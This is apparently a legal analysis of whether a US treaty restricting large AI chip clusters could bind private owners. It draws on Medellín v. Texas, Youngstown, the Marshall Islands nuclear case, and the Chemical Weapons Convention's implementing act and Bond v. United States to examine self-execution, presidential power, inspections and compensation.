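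Forced transfer to the government falls outside *Allard* because the Court relied on the dealers not having to hand anything over. Under *Horne*, the raisin case, the government must pay when it makes owners hand over their goods. Destruction would also leave the owner with none of the rights that the dealers kept. Moving chips to a supervised site is less clear-cut if the company keeps title, but keeping them in a guarded building that the company cannot freely enter is surely a "physical restraint". Even a monitoring device that inspectors attach to a chip could count as a small physical invasion, so monitoring may sometimes require compensation.

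Treaty drafters who want to avoid a large bill therefore have a reason to let owners keep their chips but restrict how they use them. This gives weaker control, because owners who still have the chips can use them to break the rules.

Such a treaty would still need a way to bind the owner. The feather ban came from a statute and its regulations. The dealers had pointed to a 1972 treaty with Japan that prohibited only the sale of birds taken illegally, and so would not have barred them from selling their old feathers. The Court gave this little weight because the treaties set a minimum level of protection and Congress could go further.

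## Medellín v. Texas: when a treaty needs an act of Congress

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) mostly determines whether a treaty can bind private people without a statute. Everyone in the case agreed that the United States had made a binding promise to other countries. The Court held that the promise was not law in American courts and that the President could not make it law on his own. If a chip agreement were worded similarly, the company in Virginia could keep its chips until Congress passed a statute.

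### A Texas murder case and a court in The Hague

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. He confessed within hours of his arrest, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The police never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, a right he had under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969. Medellín raised this violation only after his direct appeal had failed, and the Texas courts ruled that he was too late.

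Mexico took his case, and those of other Mexicans in American prisons, to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. The United States had agreed in a separate protocol to let that court decide disputes about the convention. In its 2004 judgment, *Avena*, the court ruled that 51 named prisoners had a right to a review of their convictions and sentences, even where state rules barred late claims. It let the United States choose how to provide that review.

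In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would meet its obligation by having state courts give effect to the *Avena* judgment. A week later his administration gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals still refused to reopen Medellín's case, holding that neither the judgment nor the President's memorandum was federal law that could displace the state's limits on repeat applications.

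The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five justices, and Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

### Why the promise was not law

Roberts read the protocol as letting the international court hear the dispute, but not as committing anyone to obey the result. That commitment came from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decision in any case to which it is a party. He took the phrase as a promise that governments would act later, through their political branches. He pointed out that the article did not use "shall" or "must", and he did not think it instructed judges to do anything.

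Roberts then looked at the remedy the Charter provides when a country breaks the promise. The other country may go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and the President and Senate knew about that veto when they accepted the Charter. If American judges had to apply every judgment from The Hague automatically, Roberts wrote, there would be "nothing to veto". A court could reason the same way about a chip agreement that sent all complaints to a council of governments, or allowed a wronged country to suspend its own performance.

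Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Only countries can be parties before the international court, and its judgments bind only the parties. Forty-seven countries had joined the protocol, yet Medellín's lawyers could not name one whose own courts treated that court's judgments as binding.

The Court also gave "great weight" to the executive branch's reading of the treaties, which could help the government in a chip case. Bush's lawyers had told the Court that only the memorandum, not the treaties themselves, created law that judges could enforce. A President who wanted to collect chips would argue that the treaty was enforceable as written, and could ask for the same deference. I doubt the Court would defer much if the text suggested otherwise, since Roberts thought the text was what the Senate had voted on.

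### Land grants in Florida

Roberts traced his method to two opinions about the 1819 treaty in which Spain ceded Florida to the United States. The treaty provided that land grants Spain had made before January 24, 1818, "shall be ratified and confirmed". In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), Chief Justice Marshall had to decide whether that clause by itself confirmed a grant.

Marshall explained that the Supremacy Clause requires American courts to treat a treaty like an act of the legislature whenever it "operates of itself without the aid of any ...". But when a treaty promises that the country will do something later, it "addresses itself to the political, not the judicial department", and the legislature has to act before judges have a rule to apply. Marshall thought "shall be ratified" was a promise that Congress would pass acts confirming the grants, so the Court could not confirm them itself.

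Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), Marshall's Court considered the Spanish text of the same treaty, which was equally authentic. The Spanish wording confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", so the Court reversed its earlier reading and held the clause self-executing.

Replacing the "undertakes to" language in *Medellín* with "shall" is not enough to make a treaty enforceable without an act of Congress. The English text in *Foster* used "shall", but the landholder lost because someone in government still had to act before the grant was valid. A clause under which each country "shall consolidate" its chips has the same problem.

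Justice Stevens cited a 1951 convention on plant pests that plainly leaves implementation to governments, which "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it describes. He contrasted it with an annex to the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States had not ratified. The annex makes a seabed tribunal's decisions enforceable in each country like the judgments of that country's highest court. Stevens thought "undertakes to comply" lay somewhere between the two and called the case closer than Roberts had allowed.

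### Whose intention counts?

Roberts wrote that a treaty is self-executing if its terms show that the President who negotiated it and the Senate that approved it intended it to have domestic effect. He denied that the treaty had to use any "talismanic words" to show this.

Breyer thought the Court would seldom find the treaty language it was looking for, because countries differ in how they give effect to treaties. Britain almost always needs an act of Parliament, while the Netherlands incorporates many treaties directly. Negotiators from such countries have little reason to write a clause about a treaty's effect inside the United States, so in Breyer's view the lack of one "proves nothing at all". Sloss (2012) similarly argues that judges are searching for a "fictitious intent" and have confused what a treaty means with who in the American system has authority to carry it out. He thinks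 the answer to the second question lies in the Constitution and federal statutes.

Bradley (2009) argues in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* that whether a treaty is self-executing depends on the intention of the President and Senate, not the shared intention of all the countries involved. If he is right, China would not have to agree to anything about American courts. The Senate could state its view in its resolution consenting to the treaty.

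The Senate has done this for decades, though mostly to keep treaties out of court. In the early 1990s it began attaching declarations to human rights treaties saying that the treaties were not self-executing. The Senate and the executive branch wanted any change in Americans' domestic rights to come from legislation in which the House took part. Some scholars think these declarations conflict with the Supremacy Clause, but according to Bradley, courts have consistently treated them as settling whether a treaty is self-executing.

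After *Medellín*, the Senate began to state more often whether it considered a treaty self-executing, and for the first time it declared that some were. Bradley noted that there was some question whether these new declarations were valid. A President who wanted a chip agreement to bind owners directly would therefore do better to say so in the treaty itself and also ask the Senate for a declaration. Roberts wrote that the President could ensure that a treaty contains "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability".

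Getting the Senate to declare the treaty self-executing might be the harder part. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and a group of that size that objected to officials taking private property without a House vote could insist on a declaration that the treaty was *not* self-executing. The owner would then have an easy case against the seizure.

### Breyer's 29 cases and the fight over a presumption

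Breyer's best evidence was a list of 29 decisions in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing. In 12 of them, the provision overrode state or territorial law. He could find only two decisions that treated a provision as not self-executing. One was *Foster*, which the Court had in effect reversed, and in the other Congress had acted as though a statute was necessary. Few if any of the provisions in the 29 cases were clear about whether they were self-executing. Roberts replied that these cases proved only that some treaties are self-executing and some are not, and that the lower courts regularly found treaties that were not self-executing.

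Breyer would have asked practical questions rather than looking for explicit language. In his view, judges ordinarily apply rules about property, business or compensation for injuries, but a promise to make peace is for the political branches. A specific right with a definite standard is easier to enforce than a general goal. Judges should be more reluctant if they would have to invent a new kind of lawsuit or start a constitutional conflict. Roberts objected that this test would give judges a "blank check", because senators could not know what they were voting for.

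Breyer's test would help a chip agreement in some ways, since courts are used to dealing with ownership of goods and chips are easy to count. But his long list of cases gives the government limited support, because none of them involved a federal official taking an American owner's goods. They concern inheritance, land titles, old debts, trademarks, taxes, extradition, airline accidents and similar matters. Even the case of the Schooner Peggy, a ship that Marshall returned to its French owners, is not on the list. *International Law at a Crossroads* similarly reports that, from the founding to the early twentieth century, American courts presumed a treaty was self-executing if it created a private right, such as a right under a contract, to inherit or to carry on a trade. A treaty requiring owners to surrender their chips would impose a duty on them instead of giving them a right.

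Scholars and judges also disagree about what a court should do when the text is unclear. The law professor Carlos Vázquez argues that the Supremacy Clause makes "all" treaties law, so courts should presume a treaty is self-executing unless it clearly leaves the matter to the legislature. John Yoo, another law professor, argued for the opposite presumption because he believed the founders did not expect treaties to operate as domestic law on subjects within Congress's legislative power. Bradley, who surveys the dispute, notes that courts had often enforced treaties on such subjects without a statute, which counts against Yoo's view. He also thinks recent lower-court decisions, especially on multilateral treaties, could support a presumption against self-execution.

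*Medellín* did not settle whether courts should presume that treaties are not self-executing. Stevens and the three dissenters rejected such a presumption. The majority did not announce one, but Roberts's remarks about "plainly" and "clearly" giving a treaty domestic effect have encouraged lower courts to lean toward one. In 2012 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described "an emerging presumption" against self-execution. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took no position on the presumption in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), a case about nuclear disarmament.

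The Ninth Circuit used the American Law Institute's fourth restatement of foreign relations law, then in draft. Under the draft, courts consider whether a provision is precise or obligatory enough for judges to apply directly, and whether its drafters designed it to take effect at once or expected further action from the political branches. These questions do not favor either side in advance, and they seem to me a fair summary of what courts do in practice.

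The dispute about presumptions may matter less to an owner of chips than the stakes. Bradley reports research by the law professor Tim Wu, who found that American courts had consistently enforced treaties against states that broke them, but were much more hesitant when enforcement seemed likely to conflict with the wishes of Congress. If the government asked a judge to order billions of dollars' worth of hardware out of private hands, the judge would want to know why Congress had not voted on it, whatever the official presumption.

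### Treaties that bind companies directly

Some treaties impose duties on private companies without a statute. The standard example is the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which sets rules for when an airline must pay for harm to passengers, baggage and cargo on international flights. It specifies how and where a person may bring an "action for damages" against the airline, and the Ninth Circuit cited it as a well-recognized example of a treaty that expressly provides for enforcement in court. Four of the 29 cases on Breyer's list concern airline liability. In one of them, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the convention over contrary state law.

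The convention works without a statute because it gives a judge nearly everything needed to decide a case. When a passenger sues an airline, the judge can apply the treaty's rule and order or refuse payment without waiting for any official to act. The convention also limits how much some claimants can recover, but whether such a limit requires compensation is a separate question from whether the treaty is self-executing.

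With chips, the United States itself would have to sue. Breyer's dissent gives the government some support, citing *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925) for the rule that the executive may sue to carry out treaty obligations even when no statute tells it to. So a chip agreement modeled on the Warsaw Convention might let the government ask a federal court to order each owner to hand over specified chips. The court would be applying the airline precedents to something quite different, though, because an airline that loses a case pays for a harm connected with its business, while a chip owner would be giving up lawful property without having harmed anyone.

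### What a President can do alone

If the chip agreement is not self-executing and Congress passes no law to implement it, could the President still order the chips collected on the ground that the agreement binds the United States?

The second issue in *Medellín* was whether the President alone could give a treaty domestic effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court firmly held that he could not. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Bush had "plainly compelling" reasons to comply with the *Avena* judgment, including good relations with Mexico and the protection of Americans arrested abroad. But a President can negotiate a treaty that is enforceable at home, and the Senate can approve it on those terms. If they ratify a treaty without domestic effect, only Congress can supply that effect later, by passing a statute, because otherwise the President could make law alone.

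Roberts relied on the steel seizure case, *Youngstown*, and especially on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which divided presidential actions into three groups. The President has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President is in a "zone of twilight" where the lawfulness of the action may depend on circumstances. The President has the least power when acting against what Congress wants. Bush's lawyers put his memorandum in the first group, arguing that a treaty obligation implies authority to comply with it. Roberts put it in the third. He reasoned that the Senate, by approving a treaty that was not self-executing, had implicitly refused to let it operate as domestic law, and that the President could not reverse that decision alone.

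The President still has other ways to comply with a treaty. After *Avena*, the governor of Oklahoma commuted the death sentence of one of the 51 prisoners, partly because the State Department had urged his office to consider US treaty obligations. A President could likewise persuade cloud companies to give up chips voluntarily, or move chips that the government owns. Neither would require the treaty to bind a private owner. *Medellín* also left open whether a President might sometimes set aside state law when acting under a treaty, since Roberts said he was deciding only on this President's attempt to give effect to the *Avena* judgment.

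The facts of *Youngstown* are closer to the chip problem. In April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike was due, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's mills. The companies' presidents would keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. The steel companies sued, and on June 2 they won by six votes to three.

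Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court held that Truman could not act without authority from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the emergency. A President who thought Congress was too slow to pass a chip statute would be making much the same complaint.

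Black's rule had less support than the vote suggests. According to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted that a seizure must have specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Jackson and Justice Tom Clark put more weight on Truman's having ignored other procedures that Congress had already provided. A chip owner would want to look for similar statutes. If Congress has specified how the government may acquire private property, a President who takes chips another way risks falling into Jackson's third group.

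Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, appealed to the country's treaties. He recalled that the Senate had approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2, and that American troops were fighting in Korea at the United Nations' request. The members of the North Atlantic Treaty had agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the Korean War began. Vinson argued that the President could not carry out these commitments without steel.

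Much of this argument depended on statutes, since Congress had passed laws and voted money to support the treaties. Neither treaty mentioned steel mills. Vinson's defeat therefore shows that a President cannot derive a power to seize property from a treaty's general aims. The case did not settle how the Court would have ruled if a treaty had expressly required the seizure.

Vinson had a better example in the case of Jonathan Robbins. President John Adams had issued a warrant for Robbins's arrest to carry out a treaty's extradition provisions, although no statute specified how to do it. Critics in Congress attacked Adams for this, and John Marshall, then a member of the House, defended him. Here a President did use force against a person in the United States, relying on a treaty for authority. But the precedent comes from executive practice and was cited in a dissent, and extradition concerns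 handing over a particular person whom another country wants.

The *Medellín* opinion also suggests that the President would have more authority to carry out a chip agreement if it were self-executing. Medellín had argued that the President's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" supported the memorandum. Roberts disagreed because the *Avena* judgment was not domestic law, and the President may execute laws but not make them. Under a self-executing treaty, the President would be carrying out existing law and could answer Black's objection by pointing to the treaty. It is much less certain that officials could enter a building and remove equipment without a statute setting out a procedure.

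### Crimes, money and perhaps seizures

Some things probably require an act of Congress no matter how clearly the treaty is written. Bradley's two examples are appropriating money and creating criminal liability, which lawyers generally think belong to Congress as a whole. The Ninth Circuit quoted the draft restatement's general rule that courts will treat a provision as non-self-executing to the extent that the Constitution requires a statute.

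If a chip treaty made it a crime to hide a cluster from inspectors, prosecutors could not rely on that clause until Congress enacted it. Until then, the government could at most ask a judge for an order against an owner it knew about, and the owner might be punished only for disobeying that order. That could be enough against Amazon or Microsoft, which have public accounts and well-known buildings, but it would do little about a small owner who never declared the chips.

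If Justice Douglas was right, the need for an appropriation also means that only Congress can authorize a seizure. He argued in his *Youngstown* opinion that seizing a plant is a taking, that only Congress can raise the money to pay for it, and that only the branch with the power to pay for a seizure can authorize one. Congress could approve a seizure afterward, but the seizure would be unlawful until then.

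Douglas was writing about a President who had acted alone, but his argument would seem to apply to treaties too, since a treaty cannot appropriate money. On that view, taking chips would require an act of Congress, as creating crimes and appropriating money do. This would be an owner's most complete defense, since it would work even against a perfectly drafted agreement.

There are good reasons to doubt that a court would go that far. No other justice joined Douglas's opinion, and the Court enforced the treaties in the Peggy case and *Ware v. Hylton* before anyone had compensated the losers. But those disputes were already in court, while Douglas was addressing the government taking possession of a working business, which is closer to what would happen at a data center. I expect an owner's lawyers would make Douglas's argument early, and a judge who wanted Congress to decide the matter might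 welcome it.

### How arms control treaties fare

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had detonated 67 nuclear weapons, sued in an American court to enforce Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under that article, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" toward ending the arms race and achieving disarmament. The Marshall Islands asked the court to declare the United States in breach and order it to take the steps needed to comply within a year, including calling for negotiations.

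The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2017. Judge Margaret McKeown found that Article VI had almost every sign of a non-self-executing provision. The article used the same verb, "undertakes", that had counted against Medellín. Only the President could carry out a promise to negotiate, and a new disarmament treaty would also need the Senate's consent. Terms such as "effective measures" and "at an early date" gave a judge no standard to apply. During the Senate debate, William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had assured his colleagues that nobody would be able to enforce the treaty against the United States. McKeown also ruled that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

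A well-drafted chip agreement could avoid most wording problems. It could name a date and a computing threshold, and an inspector can count chips much more easily than a judge can decide whether a negotiator acted in good faith. The harder problem is that some treaties may be too closely tied to national security for courts to enforce. Vázquez, the leading advocate of a presumption *in favor* of self-execution, suggested this in a passage that McKeown quoted in a footnote to her opinion. His example was a claim that an arms control agreement required the United States to dismantle weapons. He thought courts might have to refuse to hear such a claim even if the agreement was perfectly precise.

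The government could reply that Vázquez and McKeown were worried about judges giving orders to the President. In a chip case, the President would be asking for an order against a private company, so a court that granted it would not be interfering in diplomacy. This answers the political question objection well, but it does not create a duty that the treaty did not place on the company.

It also leaves the government without a precedent in arms control. McKeown noted that in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had described the Chemical Weapons Convention as creating obligations only for the countries that joined it.

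## Bond v. United States and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working precedent for a chip agreement because it is a disarmament treaty that affects private companies as well as governments. The United States implements it through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which shows what Congress thought officials needed before they could enter a private plant or destroy a private stockpile. A prosecution under the act led to *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court read the act narrowly and three justices argued for limits on the treaty power.

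### How the convention reaches private companies

The convention forbids governments to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It reaches everyone else indirectly, through Article VII, which requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing the same things. Each country adopts these measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in *Bond v. United States* that the convention does not specify whether the American states or the federal government should enforce the ban.

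Sloss (2015), a law professor who once designed arms control inspections for the federal government, explains in *Bond v. United States* why the Convention's drafters cared about private stockpiles. An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, so a country could lawfully stockpile them and then use them on short notice. A ban limited to government stockpiles would have had a similar weakness, because inspectors would have found it hard to tell whether a stockpile really belonged to a company, and a government that wanted weapons could have seized a private stockpile.

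Similarly, an AI chip agreement that covered only government computers would miss most of the computing capacity in the United States, and the government could later take over a private data center. Sloss adds in a footnote that the Constitution would constrain the US government if it tried to seize private chemicals. The Convention's drafters were thinking of countries with weaker property rights.

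The convention is not meant to take chemicals away from industry, though. Article VI, reproduced in *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, preserves each country's right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. In return, governments file annual declarations and let inspectors into the relevant plants. A chip agreement that only monitored data centers would follow this pattern. MIRI's draft would go further by moving every cluster above its threshold into a monitored facility, whatever the owner was using it for. The convention is therefore a good precedent for declarations and inspections, but a weaker one for taking lawful equipment from a company that uses it peacefully.

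The United States was also slow to put the convention into practice. It signed in January 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), a Senate committee approved the treaty in the next Congress, but it apparently lacked the votes and never reached the floor. The Senate consented in 1997, as the treaty's deadlines approached, and attached pages of conditions. The convention took effect that April and gave each member thirty days to make its first declaration.

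Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, as part of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. In June 1999, President Clinton's *Executive Order 13128* assigned the Commerce Department to write the reporting rules for companies. So for more than two years, the United States owed other countries information about private plants but had no rules under the act requiring the plants to supply it. A similar delay under a chip agreement would give owners plenty of time to sell or scatter their hardware.

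### What Congress put in the act

The act, reproduced in *General Provisions* on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, makes it a crime for any person to knowingly make, acquire, own, possess or use a chemical weapon. An offender can go to prison for any number of years, or face the death penalty if someone dies. The Attorney General can instead sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, or ask a court for an injunction.

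Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Congress could also define a forbidden chip cluster by its intended use, but inspectors would find that hard to check because an owner can switch a cluster from permitted work to a forbidden training run without changing the hardware.

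Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal forfeitures; destruction of weapons* (2021), a person convicted of the crime forfeits the property involved to the United States, and the Attorney General arranges to destroy any chemical weapon among it. A judge can issue a seizure warrant before any charge, and without notice to the owner, if there is probable cause to believe the property would be subject to forfeiture and an emergency endangers someone's life or health. The owner has to pay the government's costs of seizing, storing and destroying the property.

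Forfeiture under the 1998 act is a punishment, and a person can defeat it by showing that the property had a permitted purpose. Congress could similarly make it a crime to possess a large cluster after a certain date and confiscate any that remained. But a cloud company that handed over its chips by the deadline would have committed no crime, and it could still argue that the government had taken its property and had to pay for it. Confiscation would work best against owners who hid their chips.

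Congress dealt with declarations separately. The act calls for regulations requiring anyone who makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the convention to keep records and file reports. A company that willfully refuses can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. In exchange, the government may not release companies' confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act, with some exceptions, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Cloud companies would surely want similar protection before telling an international body how many chips they have and where.

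The act also lets federal district courts order people to do what the act or the convention requires. An official who relied on a chip treaty alone would have no such statute to cite, and would have to persuade a judge that the treaty itself allowed the lawsuit.

### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter the private areas of a business if the owner refused. They could get one by showing a judge that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan, even if they did not suspect it of breaking the law.

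The 1998 act follows a similar approach for routine inspections. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they can seek an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the plant has to file reports and that the international inspectors chose it under the convention's procedures. For some kinds of plant, the selection is random but weighted by location and by what inspectors already know about the sites. The act caps routine inspections of these plants at twenty a year nationwide.

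The requirements are stricter for a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Suppose a chip statute had the same rule, and China suspected that a company was hiding a cluster in a Virginia warehouse. China's suspicion would not be enough for a warrant. A judge would want evidence, such as power records or shipping documents, that someone had probably violated the statute.

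Such a warrant would be even harder to get under a treaty with no implementing statute. A treaty probably cannot create a crime by itself, so a judge might find no offense on which to base probable cause. The judge might have more room to approve a routine inspection if the treaty contained a detailed plan for selecting sites, but would not have instructions like those Congress gave in 1998.

Some of the act's other conditions reflect Congress's distrust of foreign inspectors. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, Environmental Protection Agency employees may not take part, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The President may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that obliges the government to give inspectors access. If a chip statute gave the President the same power, China would probably demand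 one too, and each side could then keep inspectors out of the data centers the other most wanted to inspect.

Owners who illegally obstruct an inspection face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day they continue. That could hurt a small chemical plant but would mean little to Microsoft or Amazon. Those who knowingly violate the law can also face up to a year in prison, which executives might take more seriously.

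The act is also designed for temporary inspections, whereas MIRI's draft would keep large clusters under continuous monitoring. A warrant for a single inspection would be a poor legal basis for equipment that stays in a building for years. Congress would have to authorize the monitoring specifically, and courts would have to decide whether it was reasonable.

### Compensation for owners

The act lets anyone sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if officials take their property under the act or the convention without just compensation. This covers takings by American officials and by employees of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that sends the inspectors. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent. The act also treats anything officials do under the convention as an action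 by the United States for a public purpose.

A provision like that last one would be very useful to a chip owner. MIRI's draft gives an international body a role in moving and destroying chips. If a foreign employee of that body wrecked a company's hardware, the government might argue that it had not taken anything itself. The 1998 act rules out that defense for chemicals, but without a similar statute for chips, the owner would have to defeat that argument in court.

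The rest of the procedure is harder on owners, who must give notice a year before they sue so that the State Department can first try diplomacy and other remedies. They must also produce initial evidence that inspectors disclosed or took proprietary information without permission. Read literally, this condition applies to every takings claim under the act, even one about a piece of equipment. The Congressional Research Service found that the main concerns in the ratification debate were how to protect inspected businesses and whether the treaty would bring about disarmament. Congress seems to have been thinking mostly about stolen trade secrets. A chip statute would need different language to cover hardware worth billions of dollars.

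Congress also wanted to recover any money the United States has to pay because of an inspector's actions. The act calls for at least ten years of sanctions on the inspector responsible. Foreign companies that knowingly helped to reveal American business secrets face the same sanctions, and foreign governments that did so face at least five years of them.

Another section bars the government from requiring people to give up constitutional rights related to the convention in order to win a federal contract. A similar ban would matter for chips because the large cloud companies do a lot of business with the government. Without one, officials might use contracts to get what they could not get by treaty, for example by asking a company to waive compensation to keep its government work.

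The Congress that implemented a major disarmament treaty expected that officials might take property under it and assumed that the Constitution would require the government to pay. This does not prove that the Takings Clause would have protected owners if Congress had said nothing.

### The Bond prosecution

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her husband was the father. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought a vial of another toxic chemical, potassium dichromate, on Amazon. Over the next several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes could see the chemicals and nearly always avoided them, but once she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

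The local police took no action and eventually told Haynes to call the post office. Postal inspectors put up cameras, which recorded Bond stealing mail and putting one of the chemicals in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

Bond argued that punishing an assault like hers was a matter for Pennsylvania and that a treaty could not give Congress power over it. All nine justices voted to reverse the decision against her (SCOTUSblog, *Bond v. United States*), but only five others joined Roberts's opinion. Roberts concluded that the act did not cover what Bond had done, so he did not decide how far Congress's power extends.

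Roberts relied on a clear-statement rule. The states are mainly responsible for punishing local crime, so courts do not read a federal law as taking over that job unless Congress clearly indicates that it should. He applied the rule even though the statute carried out a treaty. The act's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover Bond's chemicals, but he did not accept a broad definition as a clear indication. He thought an ordinary speaker would not call her chemicals weapons. On the government's reading, he reasoned, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be committing a serious federal crime. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault and harassment.

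Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the act plainly covered her. In his separate opinion in *Bond*, he accused the majority of calling clear words ambiguous because it disliked the result. He also complained that people who handle chemicals could no longer tell what was illegal, because the answer now depended on both the chemical and the circumstances.

Sloss criticizes the majority for a different reason. He argues that the convention covers small quantities on purpose, because inspectors can verify a complete ban much more easily than a limit, which requires detailed inventories and very intrusive inspections.

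### What the rule means for a chip statute

A chip statute could easily have the same problem as the 1998 act. If Congress copied a vague treaty definition and banned unauthorized possession of "any processor capable of AI computation", the ban would cover laptops, phones and game consoles. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, and owners of medium-sized clusters might not know for years whether the statute applied to them.

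The rule would be much less useful to a large cloud company. *Bond* was about local crime, which states have always punished, whereas states have no long tradition of deciding who may own large AI clusters. Anyone would expect a law about AI hardware to cover a data center with tens of thousands of chips. A *Bond* argument would work best in marginal cases, such as that of a university researcher who faces prison because a laboratory owns one chip over the limit.

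Congress can avoid most of this trouble by naming the covered chips, setting the limit in H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one NVIDIA H100 chip), and stating that the ban applies to possession within a single state and for any purpose. As Dodge notes, *Bond* left Congress free to cover even conduct like Bond's if it made its intention clear.

A narrow reading of the implementing statute might harm a chip agreement more than it harmed the chemical weapons treaty. Dodge argues that *Bond* did not put the United States in breach of the convention, because the convention lets countries rely on local enforcement and Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault. If a court exempted some clusters from a chip statute, there would probably be no state law to cover them. The United States might then have an obligation to China to control hardware over which no American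 official had authority. MIRI's draft already involves the difficulty Sloss describes because it sets a limit above zero, and a vague exemption created by a court would make inspections even harder.

Roberts wrote that the federalism rule applies to the statute, "unlike the Convention". That distinction does not help an official who has only a treaty, because a judge has at least as much reason to insist that the treaty clearly covers the owner if it must operate as domestic law without a statute. An official who relied on a loosely worded treaty would have trouble showing both that it is self-executing, under *Medellín*, and that it clearly covers the owner, under the reasoning in *Bond*.

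### Can a treaty give Congress more power?

Scalia then addressed the constitutional question that the majority had avoided. In *Missouri v. Holland*, the Supreme Court had said that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass a law to carry it out. Scalia thought that was wrong, and only Justice Clarence Thomas joined him on this point.

Scalia's argument depends on the word "make". The Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying out the government's powers, including the power "to make Treaties". Scalia argued that Congress may therefore help the President make a treaty, for example by paying for negotiators. Once the treaty exists, however, the making is over, so he concluded that a law carrying out its promises must come under one of Congress's other powers. Rosenkranz, whose 2005 argument the opinion largely adopted, welcomed it in *Justice Scalia's masterful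 concurrence in Bond v. United States* (2014).

Scalia feared that Congress could otherwise gain power over nearly anything by finding a willing foreign partner. He imagined an Antipolygamy Convention that let Congress rewrite state inheritance law. The government replied that his position was odd, because a self-executing treaty might then be able to do things that a treaty and a statute together could not. Scalia did not concede that self-executing treaties have no limits, but he thought the difference made sense because the President and two-thirds of the Senate must agree on every detail of a self-executing treaty. They can agree much more easily on a vague promise that lets Congress legislate on a new subject.

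Scalia's argument is an objection to the statute, so it would not apply to a chip treaty that specified the hardware, dates and procedure and took effect without implementing legislation. An owner resisting such a treaty would need other arguments. Thomas's separate opinion provides one by quoting Alexander Hamilton, who wrote that treaties are "not rules prescribed by the sovereign to the subject" but agreements between sovereigns. The owner could use this argument because an order to hand over chips looks very much like a rule prescribed to a subject.

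An agreement with China should satisfy Thomas's rule against treaties on purely domestic affairs, but the history he cites is less favorable to a chip agreement. He observed that treaties made before the Constitution that changed private rights inside the United States dealt only with foreigners or their property. The Jay Treaty altered state land law only for British subjects. Most of the older cases that help the government also involved the rights of foreigners. French owners recovered a ship in the Peggy case, and a British creditor collected a debt in *Ware v. Hylton*. A chip agreement would take American property from American companies and give no foreigner a right to it.

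An owner could base an argument on this, but it would probably fail. Thomas also cited early writers who listed promises not to fortify certain places among the proper subjects of treaties. A promise to limit large computing clusters is similar, because each country gives up a source of strength on its own soil in return for the other's restraint.

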